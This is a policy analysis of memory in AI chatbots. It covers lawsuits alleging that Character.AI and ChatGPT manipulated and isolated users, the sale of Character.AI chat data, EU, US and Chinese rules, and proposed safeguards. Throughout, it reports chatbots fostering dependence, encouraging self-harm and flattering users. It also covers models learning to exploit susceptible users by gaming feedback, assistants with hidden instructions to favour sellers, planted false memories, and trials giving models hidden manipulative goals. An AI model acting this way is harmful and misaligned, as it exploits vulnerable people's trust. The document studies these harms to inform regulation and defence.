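Several families have sued Character.AI. In the best-known case, which began in October 2024, Megan Garcia alleged that long and intimate conversations with the company's chatbots led to the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). State attorneys general later said the families' suits alleged that the chatbots psychologically manipulated and isolated children.

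No court decided whether these allegations were true. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026) traces the cases through court records. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The judge also held that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design rather than ideas expressed in it. In January 2026, the parties told the court they had agreed in principle to settle. Garcia's case was dismissed in October, and she cannot file the same claims again. Three other family suits ended the same way that month.

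Kentucky's attorney general has also sued Character.AI. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, reports that a newly unredacted complaint accuses the company's chatbots of encouraging users to starve and harm themselves. These allegations are more about harmful content than dependence. Character.AI has since added safety measures, and Oberoi couldn't reproduce the behaviour.

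The cases against OpenAI are newer. Florida sued in June 2026 and eight more states on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. The states also allege that it used sycophancy and imitated human emotion to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. According to Moen, no court had ruled on any of the state suits by 25 October.

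Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs, announced three suits in October alleging that ChatGPT exploited users' vulnerabilities to make them dependent on it. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide, alleges that months of philosophical conversations convinced him that life was suffering. The other two plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that sustained manipulation caused psychosis. Their lawyers say that ChatGPT exploited Hill's longing to communicate with a dead loved one. The lawyers expected all three suits to join a group of similar cases in a San Francisco court.

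In these accounts, the alleged cause of dependence is the product's overall design, so the contribution of memory is unclear. To isolate it, a court would need to see which stored details the system put into the prompt before each harmful reply. Companies may have to hand over such records before a trial, but if they settle first, as Character.AI did, the public may never see them.

### Who gets the memories if the company fails?

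Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its platform up for sale, including users' chat histories. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the data covered more than 21 million accounts in the United States. It also included location-related data and internal risk scores for users the company had flagged. The initial terms did not require the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections, and 42 attorneys general objected to the sale.

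Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed in November, as the winning bidder for its platform in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bid was more than $32 million. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the investment firm Octave Advisors backs the bidder. Character.AI denies that it is selling to a data buyer. It says the histories will move with the platform so that people can keep their characters and conversations, and that the sale excludes the accounts of users under 18.

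That exclusion addresses one of the main objections, but it may not cover everything children wrote. Someone who confided in a character at 15 could be 18 by now, and the company's records may list a teenager who registered as an adult as one. The announcement describes the buyer as committed to high privacy standards but lists no limits on how the buyer may use the conversations.

The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December. If the court approves it, adult users will be able to keep talking to the same characters, and a company they didn't choose will hold what they told the characters.

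## Do laws against exploiting vulnerabilities cover assistants with memory?

Whoever ends up with Character.AI's chat histories will face legal limits on how it uses them. The European Union bans some AI manipulation, and a growing number of American states regulate chatbots. But the laws written for AI mostly protect children and a few other groups, or apply only when serious harm is likely. An adult with a private vulnerability, such as grief, depends mainly on older privacy and consumer law for protection.

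### What does the EU's AI Act prohibit?

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain uses of AI. Article 5(1)(a) bans manipulation, whoever the target is. Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting vulnerabilities, but protects only certain groups. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025.

| Condition | Manipulation ban, Article 5(1)(a) | Vulnerability ban, Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Putting an AI system on the market, into service or to use | The same |
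| Method | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Behaviour | The aim or effect is to distort it materially, by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision and so leading them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made | The aim or effect is to distort it materially |
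| Harm | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | The same |

A practice is illegal only if it meets all four conditions, and the method must plausibly have caused both the change in behaviour and the harm. The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission interprets each condition, but they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. The guidelines recommend reading the bans narrowly because breaking them carries the AI Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

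Neither ban requires anyone to have intended to manipulate the user. According to the European Commission, a system can break the manipulation ban by using manipulative techniques it learned from its training data or from gaming human feedback. The assistant in the experiment by Williams and colleagues learned them from gaming feedback. There is an exception if the manipulation is incidental and the company has taken suitable precautions. This could let some companies off too easily. Standard safety tests missed some of the harmful behaviour in that experiment, but a company that had run them might argue that it had taken suitable precautions.

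Unlike some philosophical definitions, the manipulation ban covers techniques that people notice but can't resist, as well as hidden influence. A free bet offered to someone who has admitted to a weakness for free bets could therefore qualify. The European Commission's examples of manipulation include a system that uses someone's personal data to tailor highly persuasive messages, to the point of causing significant harm. Another is a system that secretly infers shoppers' emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy, much like the upgrade offered after a night shift. Ordinary advertising based on people's preferences remains legal.

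Authorities normally ask how a technique would affect an average member of the group it targets. Because this test may not work for highly personalised manipulation, the guidelines allow an authority to consider the effect on one particular person in such cases. This matters for assistants with memory because a message about one user's late mother would have no effect on the average user.

### Grief, debt and a lonely teenager

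Suppose a user told an assistant that their mother had died. On the anniversary, it writes, "She deserves better than a few photos on your phone. Order the memorial book tonight for €400." The vulnerability ban probably doesn't cover this. The European Commission reads "specific social or economic situation" as a legal status or membership of a vulnerable group, not as a fact about one individual. It excludes loneliness and grievances because anybody can experience them. Its guidelines don't mention bereavement, but the same reasoning applies. The ban could still protect this user if, for instance, their grief had become a long-term mental illness that counted as a disability.

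The manipulation ban could still apply, since the message uses a psychological weakness to push for a quick decision. But the harm is probably not significant, because most people can recover from spending €400 on a book they didn't want. Significant harm would be much easier to establish if the assistant had spent a year selling conversations with an imitation of the user's mother, and the user had used up their savings on them.

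Another user has told the assistant that they owe €15,000 on credit cards and can't keep up with the payments. When they mention a new letter from a debt collector, it recommends a loan at 40% interest from a lender that pays commission. The vulnerability ban probably does apply here. The European Commission accepts that over-indebtedness may count even if it is temporary, and gives the example of an algorithm that advertises predatory financial products to people in low-income postcodes. A note about someone's debts is a far more precise way to find such people than a postcode. An authority wouldn't have to show that the assistant had impaired the user's ability to make an informed decision, and the loan is likely to cause serious financial harm.

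It is less clear whether being short of money for a while counts as a vulnerability. The airline customer in the tests by Jiang and colleagues stood to lose $270 by taking the voucher instead of the refund, a loss that might not count as significant harm. The bans allow helpful uses of the same information, so an assistant that remembers a user's debts could suggest free debt advice.

The third user is 15 and has told a companion chatbot that nobody at school talks to them. Whenever they are about to leave for football practice, it writes, "They ignored you last time. I never would." The vulnerability ban covers age but not loneliness alone, so the company might argue that loneliness, not youth, made the teenager easy to influence. That would be hard to argue, because the European Commission describes children as particularly likely to become attached to AI. One of its examples is a humanlike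 system that fosters unhealthy attachment in children and manipulates how long they spend with it. The protection based on youth ends when the user turns 18, even though the chatbot can keep all its notes.

Memory may also weaken a company's defence. Under the guidelines, a company isn't responsible for harm from outside causes it couldn't reasonably foresee, such as a user becoming depressed because of events in their personal life that the system doesn't know about. But an assistant with memory may well have a note about such events in a user's life.

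### Does harm that builds up slowly count?

The European Commission acknowledges that psychological harm may accumulate over time without being obvious at first, and gives the example of a companion app whose emotional cues make people dependent on it. Authorities can consider cumulative effects, how long the harm lasts and whether it is reversible. Even short-lived effects may be significant if they happen often. Authorities can also act before any harm occurs, as long as it is reasonably likely.

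Gradual harm is much harder to prove, however. No single message to the teenager would look serious. An authority would need months of conversations, the notes the chatbot drew on for its replies, and evidence that the chatbot had made things worse rather than just been in use during a bad year at school. The company could point to Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, in which memory had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health, although that trial involved adults and reported averages. It could also argue that its chatbot was merely engaging, since the guidelines allow humanlike companions that hold people's attention if they aren't likely to cause unhealthy attachment or other serious harm.

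The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the threshold for both bans is high and partly subjective. *EU lawmakers raise pressure to crack down on AI-fueled online harm* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in January 2026, EU lawmakers concerned about companion chatbots questioned the weak enforcement of the AI Act and other digital laws.

### What does data protection law add?

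The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects adults as well as children and applies even without significant harm. A company needs a legal basis for using personal data, must collect it for stated purposes, and generally can't reuse it for a purpose incompatible with those. Someone who mentions a debt to get help with a budget has not obviously agreed to receive loan offers based on it. But if the company's stated purpose is as broad as "personalising your experience", a regulator would first have to show that this purpose is too vague or doesn't cover the offer.

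Stricter rules apply to special categories of data, such as health, religion and sexual orientation, which a company can usually process only with explicit consent. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can belong to these categories even if they reveal something sensitive only indirectly, so a stored guess such as "User has anxiety disorder" would probably qualify. A note about a death in the family, a debt or a lack of friends wouldn't, unless it also revealed something about the user's health. The strictest rules don't cover much of what a persuader would want to know, including most of the psychological insights that Dash and colleagues found in saved ChatGPT memories.

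The GDPR also regulates profiling, which means evaluating someone's personal traits by automated means. People can object to profiling for direct marketing at any time, and the company must then stop. This right helps only if they realise that a friendly recommendation is marketing. The law also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a "significant effect" is broader than the AI Act's "significant harm". However, an assistant that recommends a loan has arguably not made a decision about the user.

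The most flexible rule is the GDPR's fairness principle, which forbids companies from using personal data in ways that are misleading, unexpected or unjustifiably harmful to the person. A sales message that exploits a bereavement could well break it. European regulators already treat manipulative design as unfair when it steers people into weakening their privacy. Applying the principle to what an assistant persuades people to buy would extend it beyond those privacy cases.

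The GDPR gives children extra protection. A joint letter on proposed changes to the AI Act (Eurochild, 2026) cites a passage that calls for special care when companies use children's data for marketing or to build personality profiles. If a company relies on consent, a parent must give it for any child below an age that each country sets between 13 and 16.

Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind the companion app Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data in 2023 and fined it €5 million in 2025. It found that Luka had lacked a proper legal basis for processing the data, had told users too little about the processing and had no effective age checks. A regulator can therefore act against a companion app under data protection law without proving manipulation. The decision did not settle whether Replika may influence users by drawing on what they have confided.

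### Consumer law and online platforms

Consumer law is probably the best remedy in the bereavement case. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive selling, whether or not it causes significant harm. The European Commission explains that an authority only has to show that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision, and that even accurate information can mislead because of how a company presents it.

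When authorities assess whether a practice is aggressive, they must consider its timing and whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the customer's judgement. The anniversary message fits this description closely, and the assistant's stored note would be evidence of what the seller knew. The company might reply that only its software had this information, but the company chose to connect that software to a shop. The directive is less useful to the teenager, who hasn't bought anything.

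The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and search engines. It bans dark patterns, which are designs that deceive or manipulate users, and requires platforms open to minors to protect their privacy and safety. It is less clear how far these rules protect people who use a chatbot in its own app. MLex's *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes* describes such chatbots as in a regulatory grey area under both the DSA and Britain's Online Safety Act.

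The EU has since decided to regulate ChatGPT more strictly, as Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reported on 31 August. These are presumably the DSA's rules for very large services, which must assess and reduce the risks their design creates for society. An assessment of ChatGPT could cover its memory, although the DSA doesn't set specific limits on what an assistant may remember.

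The Commission is also preparing a Digital Fairness Act to update consumer law. In a 2024 review, it criticised advertising that exploits people's personal problems, financial difficulties or negative moods. The bereavement and debt cases fit that description well. The act was still "forthcoming" on 24 September 2026, according to *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026). *Protecting children's minds*, an advocacy article by Telos, expected the Commission to propose it in the last quarter of 2026.

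### A European plan to switch off memory for children

The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published on 17 September 2026, would regulate memory directly. According to *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026), it would by default bar chatbots that minors can use, both companions and general-purpose assistants, from reusing anything from a minor's earlier conversations. The rule also covers analysis of those conversations, so it should apply to an inferred note such as "User is lonely" as well as to the minor's own words. A safety exception would let a chatbot take into account, for example, that a child had mentioned suicidal thoughts the evening before.

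Companies would also have to avoid simulating relationships in ways likely to make children emotionally dependent. They would have to assess the risks before launch and, unless they are small, keep monitoring them afterwards. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors.

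This approach would make the teenager's case much simpler, because an authority could ask whether the chatbot had used an earlier conversation without a safety reason, instead of proving that months of messages had caused serious harm. The rule would also remove some harmless memories, such as which kinds of fractions a child finds hard. Adults could lose the chatbot's memory feature too because, as Galissaire explains, the chatbot rules apply unless the company has confirmed with an age check that the user is over 18.

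The proposal sets a minimum age for social media accounts but not for chatbots, even though some young children already confide in AI. In a YouGov survey of 970 French children and teenagers, 14% of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI said they confided in it (Galissaire, 2026, *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*).

The proposal's ban on encouraging dependence may be the hardest part to apply. Roeingh points out that a child can find comfort in a chatbot without becoming dependent on it, and that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. The proposal also doesn't expressly cover training, which may be what made the chatbot so agreeable. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, argues that existing EU law doesn't adequately address children's emotional dependence on chatbots. Its *Feedback on the Proposed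 EU KIDS Act* (2026) supports the proposal but calls for protections that are clearly defined and independently verified. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on the text.

### New York's twelve-hour limit

A New York law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 limits how chatbots can use memory with minors. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve kinds of chatbot feature as unsafe for people under 18, including flattery, emotional appeals and encouragement to keep secrets. Another is using information about a minor's health, well-being or personal life that the minor gave the chatbot more than twelve hours ago or in any earlier session.

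The twelve-hour rule prevents a company from avoiding the law by keeping one conversation open for months. However, the law applies to information acquired "from the user", so it is unclear whether it covers something an assistant found in a teenager's email or inferred from their writing style. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, adds that the law doesn't define a session, and that it restricts using this information but not storing it. A company could therefore keep the information until the user turned 18 and then start using it.

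The law covers any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and adapts its replies over time, not just companions. It exempts chatbots for customer service, research and technical help only if they can't respond on other subjects, so it would normally cover a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on them.

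A company may offer the listed features only to people it has determined to be adults by an approved method, and ticking an "I am over 18" box isn't enough. Adults who don't want to prove their age will therefore get an assistant that can't use what they confided in earlier conversations. That would protect them from some kinds of influence, although that isn't the law's purpose.

Unlike the European proposal, New York's memory rule has no exception for safety. Brinsa repeats an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. The chatbot could still ask every user about allergies, but the rule might bar it from using the earlier remark to warn the child. The same problem arises if a teenager mentioned suicidal thoughts the evening before.

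Lawmakers approved the bill in June 2026, unanimously in the state Assembly, despite opposition from technology and business groups (Bloomberg Government, *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October. In a memo on an earlier version, *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State objected that the definition was far too broad and covered every generative AI tool with a text or voice interface. According to Brinsa, Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, argues that companies may have to restrict tutoring and homework tools and that the vague wording raises free speech concerns. The bill's sponsor pointed to chatbots that pretend to be sad when young users leave. De Freitas and colleagues found similar behavior in their audit of companion apps.

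### What do other American laws require?

Other state laws mostly don't address memory. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compared twelve laws on companion chatbots before New York passed its new one. Those in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI and to direct users who express suicidal thoughts to help. Ten also protect minors, generally by requiring reasonable measures against sexual content, emotional manipulation and features that maximise engagement. The features the laws share don't include a limit on using remembered details.

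California's SB 243, enacted in October 2025, counts a chatbot as a companion only if it can meet someone's social needs and "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". The law firm ZwillGen, which quotes this definition, expects it to cover most general-purpose language models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* lists several exclusions, such as customer service bots and stand-alone voice assistants, and warns that it may be hard to tell when repeated contact becomes a sustained relationship. Memory can thus bring a product within the law, but the law's main duties do not concern memory. For example, a chatbot must remind users under 18 every three hours that it is not human.

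A newer California law, SB 1119, adds risk assessments and independent audits, and generally requires companies to take "reasonable measures" against harmful behaviour. Brinsa contrasts this with New York, where a single bad reply might break the law even if the company had been careful. An audit could examine how a chatbot uses its notes across many conversations, so it might catch gradual harm that nobody would notice in one reply.

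Two proposals would more directly limit the data a chatbot can use in its answers. The federal *Youth AI Privacy Act* would, according to Senator Markey's office, restrict the data a chatbot can use to personalise replies to minors, and ban it from profiling them or showing them advertisements. It would also ban features that encourage minors to use a chatbot more, such as push alerts. A model state bill from EPIC (2026), a privacy group, would protect adults as well by restricting the use of personal data from outside the chatbot when generating replies. That would help with an assistant that reads someone's email, but not with one that remembers what they told it.

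Such rules are still unusual. In *We need to talk about chatbot privacy*, Zweifel-Keegan observes that American chatbot bills address safety more often than privacy. Some critics want fewer bills. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) warns that nearly 100 state bills could create a patchwork that is hard to comply with and does little for children. Ambrose opposes age verification and blanket bans, and prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Parental controls may help the teenager in the example, but not the adult with debts.

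### Regulators with broader powers

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices even without a law specific to chatbots. It can also enforce a separate law that protects the data of children under 13. EPIC's *How existing laws apply to AI chatbots for kids and teens* suggests that a chatbot company that collects data too broadly could violate both the ban on unfair or deceptive practices and the children's data law.

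Two earlier FTC cases, both from 2023, raise issues related to assistant memory. The online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after the FTC accused it of sharing users' health information with advertising platforms despite promising to keep it private. The company used this information, which people had provided to get help, to find customers. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over claims that it had kept children's recordings from its voice assistant Alexa for too long and undermined parents' requests to delete them. Both cases concerned what the companies kept or shared, and neither decided whether an assistant may use a stored detail to persuade the person who supplied it.

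In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to provide information about their companion chatbots. It asked how they assess the effects on children, how they make money from engagement and how they use personal information from conversations. The orders were part of a study and didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law, but the answers could show whether a company uses remembered details to keep people talking.

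In December 2025, China's internet regulator published much more direct draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with people emotionally. The draft protected adults as well as minors. It prohibited emotional manipulation and the use of "emotional traps" to lead people into unreasonable decisions, and it barred companies from making psychological control or dependence a design goal. Users would be able to delete their conversations, and companies would need separate consent to train models on them.

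The draft also required companies to assess users' emotions and how dependent they were, and to step in if someone showed signs of addiction. A company that did this well would know which users were most vulnerable and when. Someone could also use that information to persuade those users, so it is safe only if it is kept from anyone trying to sell something.

### Which rules apply now?

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it protects | Limit on using remembered details |
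|---|---|---|---|
| EU manipulation ban | In force | Everyone | Only if it causes significant harm or is likely to |
| EU vulnerability ban | In force | People vulnerable because of age, disability or a social or economic situation | Only if it causes significant harm or is likely to |
| GDPR | In force | Everyone | Restricts unfair or incompatible uses, with stricter rules for sensitive data |
| EU consumer law | In force | Consumers | Covers selling that exploits a known, serious misfortune |
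| EU KIDS Act | Proposed | Minors | No reuse of earlier conversations by default, except for safety |
| New York's S9051B | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Minors | No use of personal disclosures from an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago |
| California's SB 243 | In force | All users, with extra duties towards minors | No direct limit among its main duties |

If the user in the coaching example lived in the EU, the AI Act probably wouldn't help them. Its ban on exploiting vulnerabilities is unlikely to apply because the user fears losing their job but isn't unemployed, and losing £40 a month would rarely count as significant harm. The user would have a better case under consumer law if the assistant deliberately made its offer after an awful meeting and didn't mention the union's free advice. They could also object to the company using their private worries for marketing. But first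 they would have to suspect that the offer was related to what they had told the assistant in March.

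## What can reduce the risk without giving up memory?

The right to object to marketing helps only people who suspect they are being marketed to, so safeguards that don't depend on suspicion would protect users better. A safeguard needs to remove only one of the four conditions for harm: the information, the harmful aim, the opportunity to act, or the user's failure to notice or resist. But every safeguard has drawbacks, and few have been tested much.

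### Storing less

The simplest limit is an expiry date. If the note about losing a job had expired after three months, it couldn't have affected an answer in September. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system called MemoryBank that instead imitates human forgetting, reinforcing important, often-used memories and letting neglected ones gradually fade. This keeps an assistant useful but protects people poorly, because the system would keep a fear that someone mentions every week.

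Expiry can also remove things the user needs. *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?* (2026) tested assistants that compress old conversations to save space. When an allergy the user had mentioned in passing later mattered, the assistant still had it at most 1% of the time, compared with 97% when it kept everything. Earlier tests had given better results because the system had access to the later question when it chose what to discard. An expiry rule also has to be applied before that question is known, so it makes sense to let fears and moods lapse but keep facts such as allergies in a separate list that the user can check.

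Deleting one fact on request is harder than it sounds. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they live in Paris and later deletes that message. The chatbot's other replies still reveal the city, because it wrote them with the message in its context. Deleting a message $m$ properly therefore means deleting everything that depends on it:

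$$\text{Dep}(m) = \{m\} \cup \bigcup_{m' :\, m \in \text{context}(m')} \text{Dep}(m')$$

Deleting a message also means deleting every reply the model wrote with that message in its context, every reply it wrote with those replies in its context, and so on. Ohrimenko's system keeps a record of these links. For each reply, it gives the model only the relevant earlier messages, because otherwise one deletion could remove most of the later conversation. In experiments, the system deleted most of what it should have and could still answer questions about the rest.

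Current products do less well at removing what users delete. Jarin and colleagues deleted all the memories and chats of their two fictional users and then questioned the assistants again. On average, ChatGPT still revealed the detail they asked about in 17.8% of answers, Replika in 15.4%, Copilot in 10.4%, Gemini in 3.7% and Claude in 2.1%. The details included illnesses and drug use.

Another option is to keep separate memories for separate purposes. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a mild version of this on PersistBench. A language model sorted the stored notes under headings such as health, finance and romance, and could add new headings. Across seven models, the share of cases in which a note distorted an unrelated answer fell from about 56% by an average of 8.8 percentage points. The models also became slightly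 better at using helpful notes. A stricter method, which left out any note that didn't closely resemble the question, cut the distortion rate to 24% but raised failures to use helpful notes from 23% to 71%. Sorting barely changed sycophancy, which stayed at about 95%. Changing what the notes record, as MIST's fixes did, looks more promising for reducing sycophancy.

Headings wouldn't stop a seller from using someone's worries, because the model can still read every note. A real barrier would keep notes about those worries out of the prompt whenever the assistant recommends a purchase. Even that might not help in the coaching example, where the fear and the product both concern work.

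A company could also forbid its assistant to store inferred weaknesses, such as "User has anxiety disorder." The assistant would lose little, since it could still use whatever the person had chosen to tell it. But ordinary facts can reveal the same weaknesses. *InferPriv* (2026) tests this by having an assistant draft a message using someone's stored notes, then asking a second model to guess the sender's traits from the draft alone. The guess must name an underlying trait, so a heart condition might count, but "asks for a lower-sodium meal" doesn't. An assistant can also infer such traits from the current conversation, even if it has stored nothing.

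### Rewording a message before sending it

Dash and colleagues designed Attribution Shield, a tool that tries to prevent ChatGPT from storing sensitive notes about a user. It predicts what ChatGPT might store from a message, warns the user if that would be sensitive, and suggests a wording that doesn't tie the information to them. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

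The researchers built the rewording tool from open models with 20 to 32 billion parameters, using GPT-4o's rewordings as examples. They trained one version on the examples and put a few of them in the other's prompt. They then tested both versions on about 36 real messages that had led ChatGPT to store something. GPT-4o judged that the reworded message revealed less about the user in 94.4% of cases with the trained version and in all cases with the prompted one. Two of the researchers put the figures at 100% and 95.8%, respectively. They also judged that ChatGPT's answers stayed useful in 87% of cases with the trained version and 91% with the prompted one.

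These results are good, but the test was very small, and the people who judged usefulness were not the ones who had needed the advice. The researchers also didn't measure whether ChatGPT stored fewer sensitive notes after the rewording. According to *Beyond PII* (2025), people who remove private details by hand find it tedious and miss some. A tool would save them the effort, but it would have to read every message first. Rewording also doesn't suit every message. Someone who writes "I'm scared of losing my job" may want sympathy, and is unlikely to get it if the tool turns the message into a question about how employees cope with redundancy.

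### Changing what the assistant is for

An assistant with no reason to exploit a user's fear can safely remember it, so limiting what the assistant aims for preserves the most usefulness. A developer can start by changing what training rewards. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) distinguishes three things a developer might measure. Rewarding evidence that users benefited creates no conflict of interest. Rewarding satisfaction, an imperfect substitute for benefit, is mainly a question of competence, unless the developer knows that the measure misleads and keeps it because correcting it would reduce engagement. Rewarding engagement that brings in revenue creates a direct conflict.

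By this standard, Meta's training of its AI characters for engagement involves a conflict, while the thumbs-up reward in OpenAI's withdrawn update was more a failure of competence. Dropping engagement rewards isn't enough. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, models learned to exploit susceptible users from simulated approval alone. Measuring benefit would be better, but it is much slower than collecting thumbs-up ratings, which arrive in seconds. A developer might have to wait months to learn whether advice helped.

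The law could also require loyalty. Doctors and lawyers are fiduciaries, which means they must put the interests of the people who rely on them ahead of their own. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) points out that a conversational AI currently owes its users no such duty. The law professor Jack Balkin has proposed extending similar duties to online companies that hold people's data, calling these companies "information fiduciaries". Lange applies the idea to the developers of assistants that people use over long periods. These developers control the assistant's training and memory, users can't check how they use that control, and they present the product as acting for the user. The idea would cover general-purpose assistants that people have confided in for months, as well as AI companions.

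This duty is attractive because nobody has to prove harm. A trustee who puts a client's money into the trustee's own business breaches the duty even if the investment does well. Likewise, an assistant that recommended the £40 coaching plan over the union's free advice because of the commission would be disloyal even if the user enjoyed the coaching. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a shopping assistant has hidden instructions to favour certain sellers even when there is a lower price elsewhere.

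Lange argues that a developer must remove a conflict of interest if it can, and otherwise stop it from affecting decisions about users. It could do this by separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that train the model, recording the reasons for decisions, and having outsiders review its training. If none of this works, it must stop the conflicted activity. Keeping a conflict from affecting users is harder for an assistant than for a financial adviser, because an adviser's commission is separate from the advice, whereas the model may have learned to maximise engagement itself.

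Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, doubt that Balkin's proposal would solve much. They object that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests can conflict with those of users. They also fear that the proposal would make people complacent about the power of large platforms and less likely to demand stronger regulation. *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) replies in the proposal's defense. Lange's version covers only long-term assistants and is meant to add to regulation, which partly answers the second objection. The first seems less serious than it sounds, since investment firms with shareholders also owe duties to their clients. But those duties work because someone enforces them, and to enforce similar duties on AI companies, a court would need to see training rewards and system prompts that companies rarely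 publish.

A company could also limit when its assistant can influence users. It could keep product promotions out of messages the assistant sends unprompted, or hold until morning any purchase the assistant recommends late at night. Users would occasionally miss a bargain. These rules are easy to check, but whether they would prevent much manipulation is untested.

### Helping the user notice

An editable summary lets users correct wrong notes, and a list of sources under an answer can show which notes affected it. *Ghost of the past* (2024) presents an early tool that shows what a model could infer from someone's past messages and stored notes, with a confidence level for each inference. When the user edits an inference, the tool changes the underlying records. *FSFM* (2026) warns that outsiders can plant false memories that skew an assistant's answers, which is another reason to check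 the stored notes.

A list of sources can't show why the assistant used a note. If the assistant offers coaching at eleven at night because the user has just had an awful meeting, but mentions neither the meeting nor the fear, the user sees an ordinary offer. If it leaves out the union, nothing on the screen shows the omission. An incomplete list makes this worse because it may reassure people who have checked it.

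A button that showed how the assistant would answer the same question without memory would expose more. The user might notice that only the personalised answer recommended the plan, or that only the one without memory mentioned the union. But they would have to think to press the button, and it couldn't show them that the assistant had waited for a bad evening to recommend the plan.

### How do researchers measure manipulation?

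Developers need a way to measure manipulation to know whether any of these safeguards works. Google DeepMind published the largest trials with people in March 2026, in a paper titled *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026). The paper reports nine studies covering public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India.

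A third of the participants read cards that favoured one side. The others talked with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns. In one group, the model had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to oppose a policy, and instructions not to deceive. In the other, it also had instructions to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus to invest it or try a food supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

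| Subject | Effect on opinions | Effect on actions |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both AI groups changed more than the card group, with no clear difference between them | Both AI groups were more willing to sign a petition |
| Finance | Both AI groups changed more than the card group; the tactics helped only to strengthen views people already leaned towards | Both AI groups were more willing to invest their bonus |
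| Health | The tactics made people more likely to switch sides; without them, the AI strengthened existing views less than the cards did | No clear effect |

The researchers counted manipulative tactics only in the conversations about public policy, using a language model as the judge. The tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to use them and 8.8% when it wasn't, yet participants' opinions and actions didn't clearly differ between the two conditions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less opinion change, and attacks on an opposing group with more. These are correlations, and a model may have used guilt because the person was already resisting. Still, how often a model uses these tactics doesn't reliably indicate how often they work.

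Results also differed significantly between participants in India and those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a developer can't safely assume that test results from one country hold elsewhere. Subject areas are harder to compare, because the cards were unusually persuasive in the health studies, which made the AI look weaker there.

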